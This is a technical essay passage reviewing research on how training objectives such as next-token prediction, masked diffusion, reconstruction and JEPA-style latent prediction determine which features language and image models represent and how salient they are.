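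The models also differ in how they generate text. A diffusion model starts with a row of identical mask symbols, so neighbouring positions have similar vectors in the lowest layers before the network has done any processing. Masks alone aren't enough to produce LLaDA's pattern, because Dream also starts with them and doesn't have it. The diffusion objective alone isn't enough either, at least when it follows next-token training.

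We would learn little about features from even a perfectly controlled version of this comparison. The earlier toy representation stored topic as 3 or −3 and tense as 1 or −1. If we add a coordinate at the front that equals 10 for every sentence, a layer that reversed the tense of every sentence would turn (10, 3, 1) into (10, 3, −1). The cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.98, well within LLaDA's plateau. Two models could also have identical profiles even if most of the variance came from topic in one and from tense in the other. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity doesn't describe the information in a representation.

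A small experiment from March 2026, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, controls the data much better. Vicentino (2026) trained a next-token model and a masked diffusion model, both 12-layer transformers, on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for 20,000 steps. The next-token model reached its lowest validation loss at step 14,000 and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. This may be partly because the masking schedule meant the diffusion model was scored on only about half as many tokens per step.

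The two models also wrote very different openings. Of 1,000 stories from the next-token model, 99.8% began with the same word ("Once"), and only 3.3% had a unique first five words, compared with 93.4% for the diffusion model. But Vicentino used different sampling settings for the two models, including a repetition penalty for the diffusion model alone. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and each model was trained only once. Vicentino measured speed, convergence and output variety, but used no probes, similarity measures or downstream tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which features the two objectives favour. Vicentino released both models, so anyone could make those measurements.

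### Searching with diffusion models

Document search comes closer to testing salience, because many search systems rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models*, averaged each model's last-layer vectors over a text, then fine-tuned the models on 16,000 examples to give matching texts similar vectors. On a benchmark of long documents, Dream scored 62.2. The next-token models scored lower, even after extra masked training to help them use attention in both directions. Mistral scored 58.6, Qwen2.5 scored 55.9 and Llama 3 scored 42.0.

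The paper's headline result is Dream's 20-point advantage over Llama 3. Its lead over Qwen2.5, the model it started from, was about 6 points. Mistral and Llama 3 share an objective but were nearly 17 points apart, so differences between model families can be much larger than that lead. Zhang and colleagues attribute Dream's advantage to two-sided attention, which it used throughout 580 billion tokens of diffusion training. Their results can't separate the effect of training with two-sided attention from the effect of predicting masked words.

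How the vectors are read also matters. In *DiffRetriever*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) prompted diffusion models to represent a text in one or more words, added masked positions for the answer, and used the vectors at those positions. In one search test without fine-tuning, LLaDA scored 0.014 out of 1 when they averaged its vectors over the text and 0.158 when they used a single masked position. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, which the averaging method didn't use. But the training procedure would also lead us to expect a gain, because the loss applies directly to the last layer only at masked positions.

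The same researchers then fine-tuned all the models in the same way and tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets. Dream scored 0.638 with averaging and 0.671 with several masked positions, while Qwen2.5 scored 0.664 with several generated words. Whether the diffusion model scores higher than its next-token ancestor therefore depends on the readout. With the multi-word readouts, Dream and Qwen2.5 also scored closer to each other than to LLaDA (0.645) or Llama 3 (0.655). On this test, models with a shared starting point had more similar scores than models with a shared objective.

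### What Dream keeps from Qwen2.5

Dream's similarity profile closely follows Qwen2.5's, which Goel and colleagues take as evidence that the first objective has a lasting effect. They also suggest that diffusion training partly reorganised the network, because Dream-Base lost performance more gradually than Qwen2.5 when they skipped layers. But this compares a base model with an instruction-tuned one. When both models were instruction-tuned and four layers were skipped, Dream kept less of its score than Qwen2.5 on all four tests, so diffusion training hadn't made it as tolerant of skipped layers as LLaDA.

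The imprint might come from Qwen2.5's training data or architecture rather than from next-token prediction. Training a diffusion model from random weights on the same data would distinguish these explanations but would be expensive.

On another measure, Dream resembles LLaDA. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA and the next-token models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation. This normally raises a next-token model's loss. In early layers of both diffusion models, however, a very sparse approximation sometimes lowered the loss. The effect was weak or absent in the next-token models. This difference is hard to interpret because the diffusion loss covers masked tokens and the next-token loss covers every token. Still, it suggests that diffusion training changed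 Dream's early layers in a way the cosine profile misses.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looked for such changes in the connections between model components. For each model and task, they ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1,000. They used only questions that both models answered correctly. The overlap in the table is the number of connections in both lists divided by the number in at least one, and depth is the average layer, weighted by importance.

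| Task | Overlap | Depth in Qwen2.5 | Depth in Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right person in a short story | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Give a year later than the one mentioned | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic (Countdown) | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Fill a gap in a passage | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |

For the names task, Dream seems to depend on connections it inherited from its parent model. Removing the connections the two models share cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing as many unshared ones left it at 92.4%. In Countdown, where an early choice has to fit the final total, Dream's important connections were almost entirely different from its parent's and much nearer the input. The depth of the important connections changed in the same way between LLaMA-2 and a diffusion model made from it.

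Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training preserves inherited pathways where the preceding text is enough to answer, and reorganises them where the whole sequence matters. For Dream, the depth figures support this better than the overlap figures, since the gap-filling task shared more connections with Qwen2.5 than the task of naming the right person did. The individual components also changed, from important ones in Qwen2.5 that tended to favour a few output words to evidence spread over many components in Dream. The text, the method of generation and the objective all changed between the two models, and Kong and colleagues attribute the differences to the whole adaptation rather than to the objective alone.

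These results are compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding. Cosine similarity measures how far each layer turns a vector on average, and a network can reroute the computation for one task without changing that average much. Dream keeps much of its original structure after 580 billion tokens of training on a different kind of word prediction, just as the masked model kept traces of a temporary switch to next-token prediction.

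The simple learning model from Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggests a reason. In it, a contrast that starts at size e^(−δ) takes time δ/σ to learn, where σ is the contrast's strength in the data. If two contrasts are equally strong, one that starts at e^(−2) takes a third as long to learn as one that starts at e^(−6). If large networks behave similarly, later training will strengthen a useful existing feature before it builds a new one. This is only a guess about Dream, because their model is far simpler than a transformer.

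### Features that only seem new in chat models

Engineers turn most language models into assistants by training them on example conversations and then, often, with rewards. During the training on conversations, the model usually still predicts the next token, but on different text and with the loss computed only on the replies. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore mixes the effects of new data with those of any change in objective.

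A *crosscoder* makes the comparison feature by feature. It builds one dictionary of features for two models and gives each entry a direction in each of them. If fⱼ(x) is the strength of entry j on input x, and bⱼ and cⱼ are its directions in the base and chat models, then (leaving out a constant offset)

h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) bⱼ and h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

The lengths of the two directions give a score between 0 and 1:

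Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))

A score near 0.5 indicates a feature that both models share. A score near 1 seems to indicate a feature found only in the chat model, and researchers had suggested that these features were new concepts from chat training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual way of training a crosscoder can produce scores near 1 for features that the base model already has.

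The problem lies in the crosscoder's own objective. To keep few entries active at once, it adds a penalty of fⱼ(x)(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) to the reconstruction error, and this can shrink a weak direction to nothing. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, with its strength fixed at 1. For each model, the crosscoder picks the length d that minimises

(true length − d)² + d

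The best d is the true length minus one half, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder's values for d are therefore 0.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. These values give a score of 1, while the true lengths give 0.8. The method therefore classifies the feature as new, although chat training only amplified it.

The penalty can also split one feature in two, because it is the same for a shared entry as for a pair of separate entries, one for each model, and so doesn't favour the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs, one entry "base-only" and the other "chat-only", that pointed in exactly the same direction. The base model can also encode a supposedly new feature through a combination of several other entries.

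To detect these errors, they took the chat direction of each suspicious entry and found the multiple of it that best fit the base model's activations. They then divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it equally. In the example above, the ratio is 0.4. Repeating the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two problems is responsible.

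Minder and colleagues applied this test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 entries that the standard crosscoder labelled as chat-only failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder that has no length penalty and keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of text. It labelled fewer entries as chat-only but found more that passed the test.

The features that passed include ones that respond to false information, questions about the assistant itself, several kinds of reason to refuse a request, and the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. These features also helped to close the gap between the two models' predictions, so they are used as well as decodable. Some of this novelty probably comes from the data. A base model is unlikely to develop features for conversation markers, whatever its objective, because they rarely appear in its training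 data.

Minder and colleagues also mention that activations are larger in the chat model, which amplifies the features both models share. This doesn't necessarily make those features more salient, because if every feature grew by the same factor, each would still account for the same share of the variance.

*DLM-Scope* makes a similar comparison for Dream, a diffusion model. Autoencoders trained on base Dream worked almost as well on instruction-tuned Dream as autoencoders trained on the tuned model. This held at five of the six layers tested, from layer 1 to layer 23, but not at layer 27, the closest to the output. The base model's autoencoders therefore capture most of what the tuned model represents, and the clearest changes are near the point where it predicts tokens. However, an autoencoder can fit well and still miss a new feature that accounts for little variance, and a good fit doesn't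 show that the old features kept their relative sizes.

### Old directions in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and they often backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) traces this behaviour to a direction that exists before the reasoning training. The researchers computed the direction from the base model's activations on tokens shortly before backtracking. Adding it to the reasoning model's activations made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations did not have this effect.

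The later training seems to have connected an existing feature to a new behaviour. A probe for the feature alone could miss this change, because both models contain the direction and only its effect on the output differs. The result doesn't rule out new features elsewhere, since the researchers attribute only part of the backtracking mechanism to the old direction.

Later training can also make a feature easier to decode. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) compares instruction-tuned models with reasoning versions from the same families, including an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA and two sizes of Qwen. Linear probes separated solvable from unsolvable mathematics problems better in the reasoning versions throughout the network. The instruction-tuned versions already encoded the distinction, so the reasoning training sharpened it rather than creating it. The probe results do not show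 whether the feature's share of the variance changed.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a reward. Reasoning models can learn from rewards, from next-token prediction on worked solutions, or from both, and their training text differs from that of the models they are compared with. A cleaner test would train one copy of a base model on rewards and a second copy by next-token prediction on the solutions the first copy wrote. The two copies would train on much the same text, so a difference in their features would be easier to attribute to the objective.

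## Reconstruction, latent prediction and reward outside text

Researchers can vary the objective more with images and simulated environments than with text. Nearly all the language models compared so far predicted words, but an image model can reconstruct every pixel, predict a representation of a missing part of the image, or learn from a reward. In a simulated environment, researchers also control what each image contains, so they can check which features a model keeps.

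### Why reconstruction follows variance

Autoencoders rebuild their input from a short vector, called the code. In the simplest version, the network is linear. A matrix V turns the input x into K numbers, a matrix Z turns those numbers back into an image, and training minimises the average of ‖x − ZVx‖². All the rebuilt images lie in a K-dimensional space, so the network can at best reproduce the part of each image that lies in that space. If the average image is zero, the error is

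total variance − variance along the K directions kept

This is smallest when the K directions are the first K principal components.

Suppose a photograph has 100 pixels. Cloud cover moves 90 of them up or down by 1, and whether a bird is present independently moves four of the others up or down by 1. The sky then has a variance of 90 and the bird a variance of 4. An autoencoder whose code is a single number will encode the sky, because that leaves an error of 4, while encoding the bird would leave an error of 90. It will do this even if the photographs were taken only to count birds.

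Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how often this matters in practice. Let X be a table with one column of pixels per image, and Y a table with one column of labels per image. Then YᵀY records which pairs of images share a class. If P contains the principal components' patterns across the images (the eigenvectors of XᵀX), and Pₖ contains the first k of them, the measure is

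alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY Pₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖²

This measure is the share of the class structure that lies along the k leading components. A value of 1 means that a linear classifier performs as well on the autoencoder's code as on the whole image.

For images without backgrounds, such as digits, alignment was high even when the code had only 20% as many numbers as the image. It was lower for photographs, and lower still when photographs of the same kind were divided into 100 classes instead of 10. On TinyImagenet, a set of small but varied photographs, alignment rose only in proportion to the length of the code and reached 1 only when the code was as long as the image.

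They then removed components from the TinyImagenet images before training a classifier on them. The classifier was right 45% of the time with only the leading components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% of the time with only the trailing components, which held 20% (the two sets overlap). Pixel variance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. But "uninformative" is too strong a word for features that give 45%, since guessing among TinyImagenet's 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time. Some of the trailing set's lead may also come from its having far more directions, because the variance of natural images falls off exponentially from one component to the next.

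Autoencoders also learn the leading components first. Balestriero and LeCun followed several deep autoencoders through training and found that the error along the trailing components fell exponentially more slowly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found a similar order for words, but the strong contrasts between words were often useful. In photographs, the leading components are mostly smooth changes in light and colour, so an autoencoder can produce attractive pictures long before its code is very useful for recognising objects.

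Because the useful components barely affect the loss, two autoencoders can rebuild images equally well and still differ greatly in what their codes contain. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of photographs. One of each pair was trained only to reconstruct, and the other also had a classifier attached to its code during training. For a given reconstruction error, on both training and new images, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Language models also have equal-loss solutions, as "What the objective leaves undecided" explains. With a long enough code, reconstruction does not prevent a network from learning the useful features, but learning them reduces the loss very little.

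### Why hiding patches helps and adding noise does not

A *denoising* autoencoder receives a damaged image and has to rebuild the original. The damage changes what the network keeps only if it changes the ranking of the components. Suppose the damage is Gaussian noise with variance σ² on every pixel. In the linear case, the network then ranks a component with variance v by

v² / (v + σ²)

This number increases with v for every σ, so the ranking stays the same and the code keeps the same components. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this kind of noise cannot help a linear model with any supervised task.

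Masking hides patches of the image, which the network has to infer from the patches it can see. Their theorem covers this case too, and a simple example shows what changes. Let each patch stay visible with probability p, and let a pattern with variance v spread evenly over m patches that no other pattern touches. Its score works out as

v × p / (p + (1 − p)/m)

If a quarter of the patches stay visible, a pattern with variance v scores 0.25v when it is confined to one patch and 0.57v when it is spread over four. The local pattern therefore needs more than twice the variance of the spread one to stay in the code.

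Masking does not always help, because it favours whatever extends across patches, which includes many objects but also many backgrounds. In the linear theory, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On a set of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, masking reduced it at every patch size except a single pixel. The best patch size also varied between datasets and is hard to choose without knowing the task. For deep networks, Balestriero and LeCun point to masked autoencoders on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, where masking raises accuracy from about 50% to 74%.

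Zhang and Bowman's text autoencoders copied their input. Masking prevents this in text too, although the target is still the raw input.

### When matching representations does better

Latent prediction belongs to a wider family of methods called *joint embedding*. In the basic version, a network receives two altered copies of one image (cropped, recoloured or blurred, for example) and learns to give them the same vector. Another term in the loss stops it from giving every image the same vector. JEPA predicts one representation from another instead of matching them directly.

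Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved linear versions of both approaches exactly. Suppose a feature has variance v across the images and the alterations add variance t to it. Their solutions rank features by

reconstruction: v² / (v + t)

joint embedding: v / (v + t)

The second score is the fraction of the feature's variation that comes from real differences between images. The first score is that fraction multiplied by v, so an unstable feature can still get into a reconstruction code if it is large enough.

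For example, suppose a relevant feature has variance 1 and ordinary alterations add variance 1 to it, so that both scores are 0.5. An irrelevant feature, such as the background, has variance v, and engineers can also deliberately disturb it by α² times its variance. The table gives the value that α² must exceed before training favours the relevant feature over the background, given unlimited data.

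| Variance of the irrelevant feature | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no disturbance needed | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 199 | 1 |

Van Assel and colleagues prove a general result about when each method does better. Reconstruction does better when the irrelevant feature is weak, because the relevant feature's larger size is enough for reconstruction to learn it. When the irrelevant feature is strong, joint embedding needs much less help than reconstruction. They recommend joint embedding for most real data because, they argue, irrelevant features there are usually strong.

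They also prove that supervised learning has no such requirement. With enough labelled images, the irrelevant feature varies among images with the same label, so the network learns to ignore it whatever the alterations are. More images do not solve the problem for either unlabelled method. In these methods, the alterations partly replace labels by determining which differences between images the network should disregard. If the alterations change colours, for instance, a joint-embedding network will tend to discard colour, even if a later task depends on it.

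Their version of joint embedding also affects salience directly. To prevent collapse, it requires the representation's directions to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance. A feature that gets into the representation therefore has the same variance as any other direction, however large or small it was in the pixels. Linear reconstruction determines which directions the code keeps but not their scale, because the decoder can undo any rescaling.

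To test the theory on deep networks, Van Assel and colleagues damaged ImageNet photographs to varying degrees and trained linear probes on the resulting representations. Between the mildest and the most severe pixelation, probe accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% for a masked autoencoder and from 68.7% to 60.2% for DINO, a joint-embedding method. Over three kinds of damage, the relative drops averaged 25.1% for the masked autoencoder, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, another joint-embedding method. BYOL used a different architecture, but DINO and the masked autoencoder were both vision transformers, so architecture is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

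### An unpredictable bit that decides the reward

Latent prediction can miss features that are important but unpredictable. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a small environment to isolate this case. Each observation is a grey image of 12 × 12 pixels. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner shows a single bit, which the environment redraws at random at every step, and a pattern of waves that moves predictably fills the background. An agent gets a reward if its action matches the bit, so nothing else in the image matters for choosing an action.

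The bit is easy to see, but representing it increases the latent prediction loss. If one coordinate of the representation is +1 or −1 depending on the bit, the best forecast of its next value is 0, and the squared error is 1 at every step. A coordinate that tracks the waves adds no error, because its current value determines its next one.

Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives and then tried to read the bit with a linear probe. Under plain latent prediction, the probe was right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Under reconstruction it was always right. It was also always right when Pendharkar added reward labels to latent prediction. These labels work because, with random actions, a network cannot tell which actions will earn the reward unless it knows the bit. (The reward here is a label to learn from, not a score that an agent learns to maximise, so this differs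 from the reward training of language models.)

The full experiment separately varied whether the agent's action controls the bit and whether the bit affects the reward. The table gives the probe's accuracy in each case. The last column shows the case above, where the paper's two tables differ by 0.01 for plain latent prediction.

| Objective | Controlled, relevant | Controlled, irrelevant | Uncontrolled, irrelevant | Uncontrolled, relevant |
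|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction, given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction kept the bit whether or not it was useful. Only the reward labels made the network keep it when it was relevant and drop it otherwise. Pendharkar counted the bit as retained if the probe reached 75% accuracy, and labels on 2% of the 20,000 training steps, about 400 labels, were enough for that. The probe reached 72% with labels on 1% of the steps, 77% with 2%, and 100% with 5%.

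Pendharkar increased the representation from 16 numbers to 1,024, but the probe's accuracy under plain latent prediction rose only from 51% to 56%, so lack of space does not explain the failure. The representation had not collapsed either, since it still varied along roughly 40 directions. In a second environment, where Pendharkar could adjust how predictable the bit was, latent prediction kept the bit perfectly when it never changed but mostly lost it when it was random (61% accuracy).

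One row of the table doesn't fit this explanation. In the two controlled cases, the action determines how the bit changes, and the third objective gives the predictor the action. The next bit should be predictable, but the probe still found no trace of the bit. Unpredictability may not be the only reason these networks dropped it. Perhaps encoding a single bit would have done little to improve the objective when the background already offered plenty of predictable variation.

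Pendharkar notes that the evidence is also limited in scale. The experiment used tiny synthetic images and three random seeds per objective, and did not test any large pretrained model. It shows that latent prediction can lose a feature that an agent needs but, as Pendharkar acknowledges, not how often this happens with natural video.

### Features that latent prediction keeps together

A traffic light is hard to predict from a single frame, but it helps to predict the traffic. In October 2026, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argued that latent prediction should therefore keep such a feature in some circumstances, and that the mistake is to judge features one at a time. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA model represents the set of features S that maximises

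I( features in S now ; features in S at the next step )

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one set of values gives about another. The maximum is over sets that exactly fill the representation's capacity, which the term that prevents collapse determines.

Suppose the light is red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. The light alone gives 0 bits about its own future, and so does the cyclist, because whether they ride next depends only on the light. Together they give 1 bit about their future, because the current light determines the cyclist's next move. A ranking of individual features would put both at the bottom, even though the pair is predictive.

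Whether the representation keeps the light and the cyclist depends on what else could fill the same space. Two bits of fixed background would displace both, because they would give 2 bits about their own future. Levy and colleagues explain Pendharkar's result in this way, arguing that the bit predicted nothing else in the picture while the background predicted itself perfectly. By their account, the bit would have been more likely to be kept if some other visible feature had depended on it.

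The same reasoning applies to several older findings. In 2022, Sobal and colleagues found that a JEPA model represented a moving object better when the background changed at random between frames than when it stayed still. A still background is easy to predict and takes up space in the representation, while a random one only adds error. Karmann and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model of the video game Pong encoded the score, which hardly changes from one frame to the next, and suppressed the ball, which moves a long way. The same objective could therefore select different features if the interval between frames were different. In text, the interval is normally one token, and nobody chooses it with particular features in mind.

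Levy and colleagues tested the theory on sequences of small photographs, using a representation of three numbers so that features had to compete. In the first test, each frame showed two photographs and a coloured light whose next colour was always random. Each step replaced one of the photographs, and the experimenters varied how often the light determined which one. The more often it did, the more accurately probes could read the light's colour from the representation.

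In the second test, the frames contained two pairs of photographs, and each pair predicted its own future but not the other's. Strengthening a connection within one pair made its photographs easier to decode and the other pair's harder, although the other pair had not changed. So when an experiment attributes a missing feature to the objective, the feature's absence may depend on some unrelated part of the data.

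They also tried to steer the selection. When they added a loss for reconstructing one photograph, its partner in the pair became almost as easy to decode, even though the network never had to reconstruct the partner. This test used only one seed. In another test, they gave the predictor one of the photographs directly. Its partner usually became easier to decode, as expected, but in the other pair one photograph became easier to decode and the other harder, which the theory does not explain.

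The proof concerns an ideal encoder with a fixed capacity, and these experiments checked only the direction of each effect. They also measured whether features are decodable, not how salient they are. Still, the theory is more precise than "latent prediction drops what it cannot predict". Under the theory, a feature can survive by helping to predict something else later, which resembles pre-caching in next-token models.

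### From pixels to words

Yann LeCun has argued since 2022 that reconstruction wastes a network's capacity on irrelevant detail, and that networks should predict representations instead. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) applies the argument to language. It claims that masked prediction requires a network to identify each hidden word exactly, and so encourages it to favour fine lexical detail over broader meaning.

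Predicting words arguably differs from reconstructing pixels because words are already abstract. The sentence "A bird flew past" leaves out the clouds, the light and nearly everything else a photograph would show. The losses also differ. Squared error on pixels grows with the size of a feature in the image, so a large patch of sky outweighs a small bird. Under cross-entropy, a distinction between contexts matters to the extent that it changes the probabilities of words, and even a short, rare word can be decisive.

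But text has irrelevant detail of its own. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that next-token prediction is itself a kind of JEPA. In the notation used earlier, the loss for a word z after a context x is

−w_z · h(x) + log Σᵥ exp(wᵥ · h(x))

The first term matches the context's vector to the next word's, much as latent prediction matches two representations. The second term prevents collapse because it rises if the context's vector points equally towards every word. The two matched views are therefore the beginning of a document and its continuation. These share an author and style, so the paper argues heuristically that the model should use some of its directions to represent wording and style. If this is right, style in text plays a role similar to that of the still background in Sobal's videos.

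*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) analyses a different problem, which arises when latent prediction replaces word prediction entirely. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely in "She drank a cup of ___", and their vectors are +1 and −1 along some direction. Under squared error the best prediction is 0, halfway between them, and the error is 1. The network can reduce the error to 0 by giving both words the same vector, which destroys the distinction between them. A word-prediction model gives each word a probability of one half, and merging them would not lower its loss. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the extreme case in which every text gets the same vector. Latent prediction is then perfect, but word prediction is no better than guessing from overall word frequencies.

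Dinh and Vo trained a text model by latent prediction alone and compared it with BERT on 3 million sentences. On film reviews, a classifier using the frozen representations scored 50.0% for their model and 81.9% for BERT. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 33.3% and 59.7%. Their model was at chance on both tasks and found nothing in two document-search tests.

In a longer look at training, Dinh and Vo found that the representation of new text had become almost one-dimensional. Hidden text was already hard to predict long before this collapse, which fits their explanation, and five runs on different samples of sentences gave the same pattern. But the collapse came while the learning rate was still rising, and they chose the schedule to make it visible, so some of the failure may be due to the training settings. Pure latent prediction can also work on text.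 The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) notes that data2vec, which predicts representations and never tokens, gets competitive results on language as well as on speech and images. Dinh and Vo did not include data2vec in their comparison.

Most recent attempts keep word prediction and add latent prediction to it. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, used pairs of texts that express the same thing in two ways, such as an English description of a search pattern and the code for that pattern. Their loss is

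next-token loss + λ × distance( prediction from the description, representation of the code )

where λ sets the weight of the second part. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on such pairs. With the ordinary loss it wrote the right code 51.95% of the time, and with the added term 71.10%. The next-token loss was about the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. Nor does ordinary training achieve the same thing by itself, since the distance between the paired representations stayed constant when the loss did not include it.

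The added term also changed the geometry of the representations. Huang and colleagues subtracted the representation of each piece of code from that of its description, and the singular values of these differences were orders of magnitude smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is close to a direct effect on salience, because whatever distinguishes English from code now produces much less variation. To confirm this, we would also need to know the total variance of the representations, since a model could shrink the differences by shrinking all its representations.

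Both runs used the same model, data and seeds, so this comparison is cleaner than most in the earlier sections, though it wasn't perfectly even. The added term needs an extra pass through the network for each batch, and Huang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of its settings but tuned only the learning rate for the baseline. A gap of 19 points is too large for tuning alone to explain. The gap was smaller when they trained from random weights on the same dataset (60.6% against 54.4%), and there they counted an answer as correct if it began with the right code. They also pretrained a model on groups of paraphrases and reported better results on reviews after ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit can persist after training on the objective that produced it ends.

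According to the survey, the main limitation is the need for paired texts. Few documents have a second version, and the choice of pairs determines which differences the network learns to ignore, as the choice of alterations does for images. The gain from LLM-JEPA therefore comes from both the new objective and the knowledge that the paired texts mean the same thing. *ER-JEPA* (2026) builds on the method by reusing earlier training examples but still relies on paired views.

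Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, removed the need for pairs. They assume that a model's representations should move in a nearly straight line as it reads a text. For three positions s < r < t, they add the penalty

1 − cos( h_t − h_r , h_r − h_s )

which is zero when the second stretch points in the same direction as the first. On the same task of writing search patterns, a model trained with this penalty on a sixteenth of the data matched ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. The penalty kept falling after the next-token loss had levelled off, and changing its weight over a wide range left the next-token loss unchanged. As with LLM-JEPA, the researchers could rearrange the representations without making the model any worse at predicting words.

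They describe the saving in data as a direct violation of the scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to the amount of text it was trained on. Those laws describe pretraining on large and varied collections of text, but the sixteenfold saving comes from fine-tuning an already trained model on one synthetic dataset. Straighter paths may suit that dataset's short descriptions and regular code better than a novel or a conversation.

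## What the objective leaves undecided

Next-token loss depends only on a model's predictions, so Huang and colleagues could straighten a model's representations without changing its loss. Many different representations lead to the same predictions, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. Researchers call training's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss *implicit bias*.

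The simplest way to change a representation without changing the predictions is to rescale it. A model's logits are Wh, where h is the last layer's representation and W holds the word vectors. For any invertible matrix A,

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

so a network that computes Ah and stores WA⁻¹ gives every word the same probability as before. In the toy representation h = (3a, b), topic (a) accounts for 90% of the variance and tense (b) for 10%. Let A divide the first coordinate by three and multiply the second by three. The representation becomes (a, 3b), and the shares become 10% and 90%. The word vectors change in the opposite way. A word with the vector (1, 2) had the logit 3a + 2b. Its new vector is (3, 2/3), and its logit is still 3a + 2b.

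Other choices of A would give topic any share strictly between 0 and 100%, so the loss alone can't explain why topic is more salient than tense. Representations lower in a network can be rescaled in the same way, although the nonlinear steps between layers limit which rescalings the next layer can undo.

### What two models with the same predictions must share

Theorems about *identifiability* show how much a model's predictions reveal about its representations. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, consider two next-token models that share a vocabulary and give the same probability to every token after every text. Suppose that the vectors have the same length in both models. Suppose also that, in one of them, the context vectors point in enough directions to span the whole space, and so do the differences between word vectors. This second assumption is the *diversity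 condition*. The last-layer representations then satisfy

h₁(x) = M h₂(x) for every text x

where M is a single invertible matrix. Marconato and colleagues adapt this result from Roeder and colleagues (2021) and extend it to models that fail the diversity condition or have vectors of different lengths. In those models, the linear match covers only the part of each representation that affects the predictions. The rest can differ in any way at all.

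Many linear properties survive multiplication by M. Suppose a linear classifier with weights v predicts, from the first model's vector for a text, whether the model would answer "yes" if the next words were "Is the text written in English?" Since v · h₁ = (Mᵀv) · h₂, a classifier with weights Mᵀv gives the same results in the second model. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, either every model with the same predictions has such a classifier or none does. Under the diversity condition, parallel lines also stay parallel. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is in the other too.

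But M can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the variance along them. For example, M could rescale (3a, b) to (a, 3b). Two models can therefore make identical predictions and share every linearly decodable feature, but have those features in opposite orders of salience.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relate the representation to the concepts behind a text. They assume that hidden, discrete concepts such as topic and tense generate the words, and that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities. They then prove that

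h(x) ≈ B × [log p(c₁ given x), log p(c₂ given x), …] + constant

where each cᵢ is one combination of values for all the concepts. The result needs the diversity condition and three further assumptions. The context and the next token together must leave little doubt about the concepts. Swapping one of certain reference tokens for another must barely change the concepts' probabilities given the token alone. The swap must also barely change the logarithms of their probabilities given the token and the context together.

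This helps to explain why linear probes find recognisable concepts in language models. It doesn't explain the concepts' sizes, because B is the product of two matrices and only one comes from the text. The other is the inverse of a matrix of differences between the model's word vectors, so if those vectors shrink along some direction, the representation stretches to compensate.

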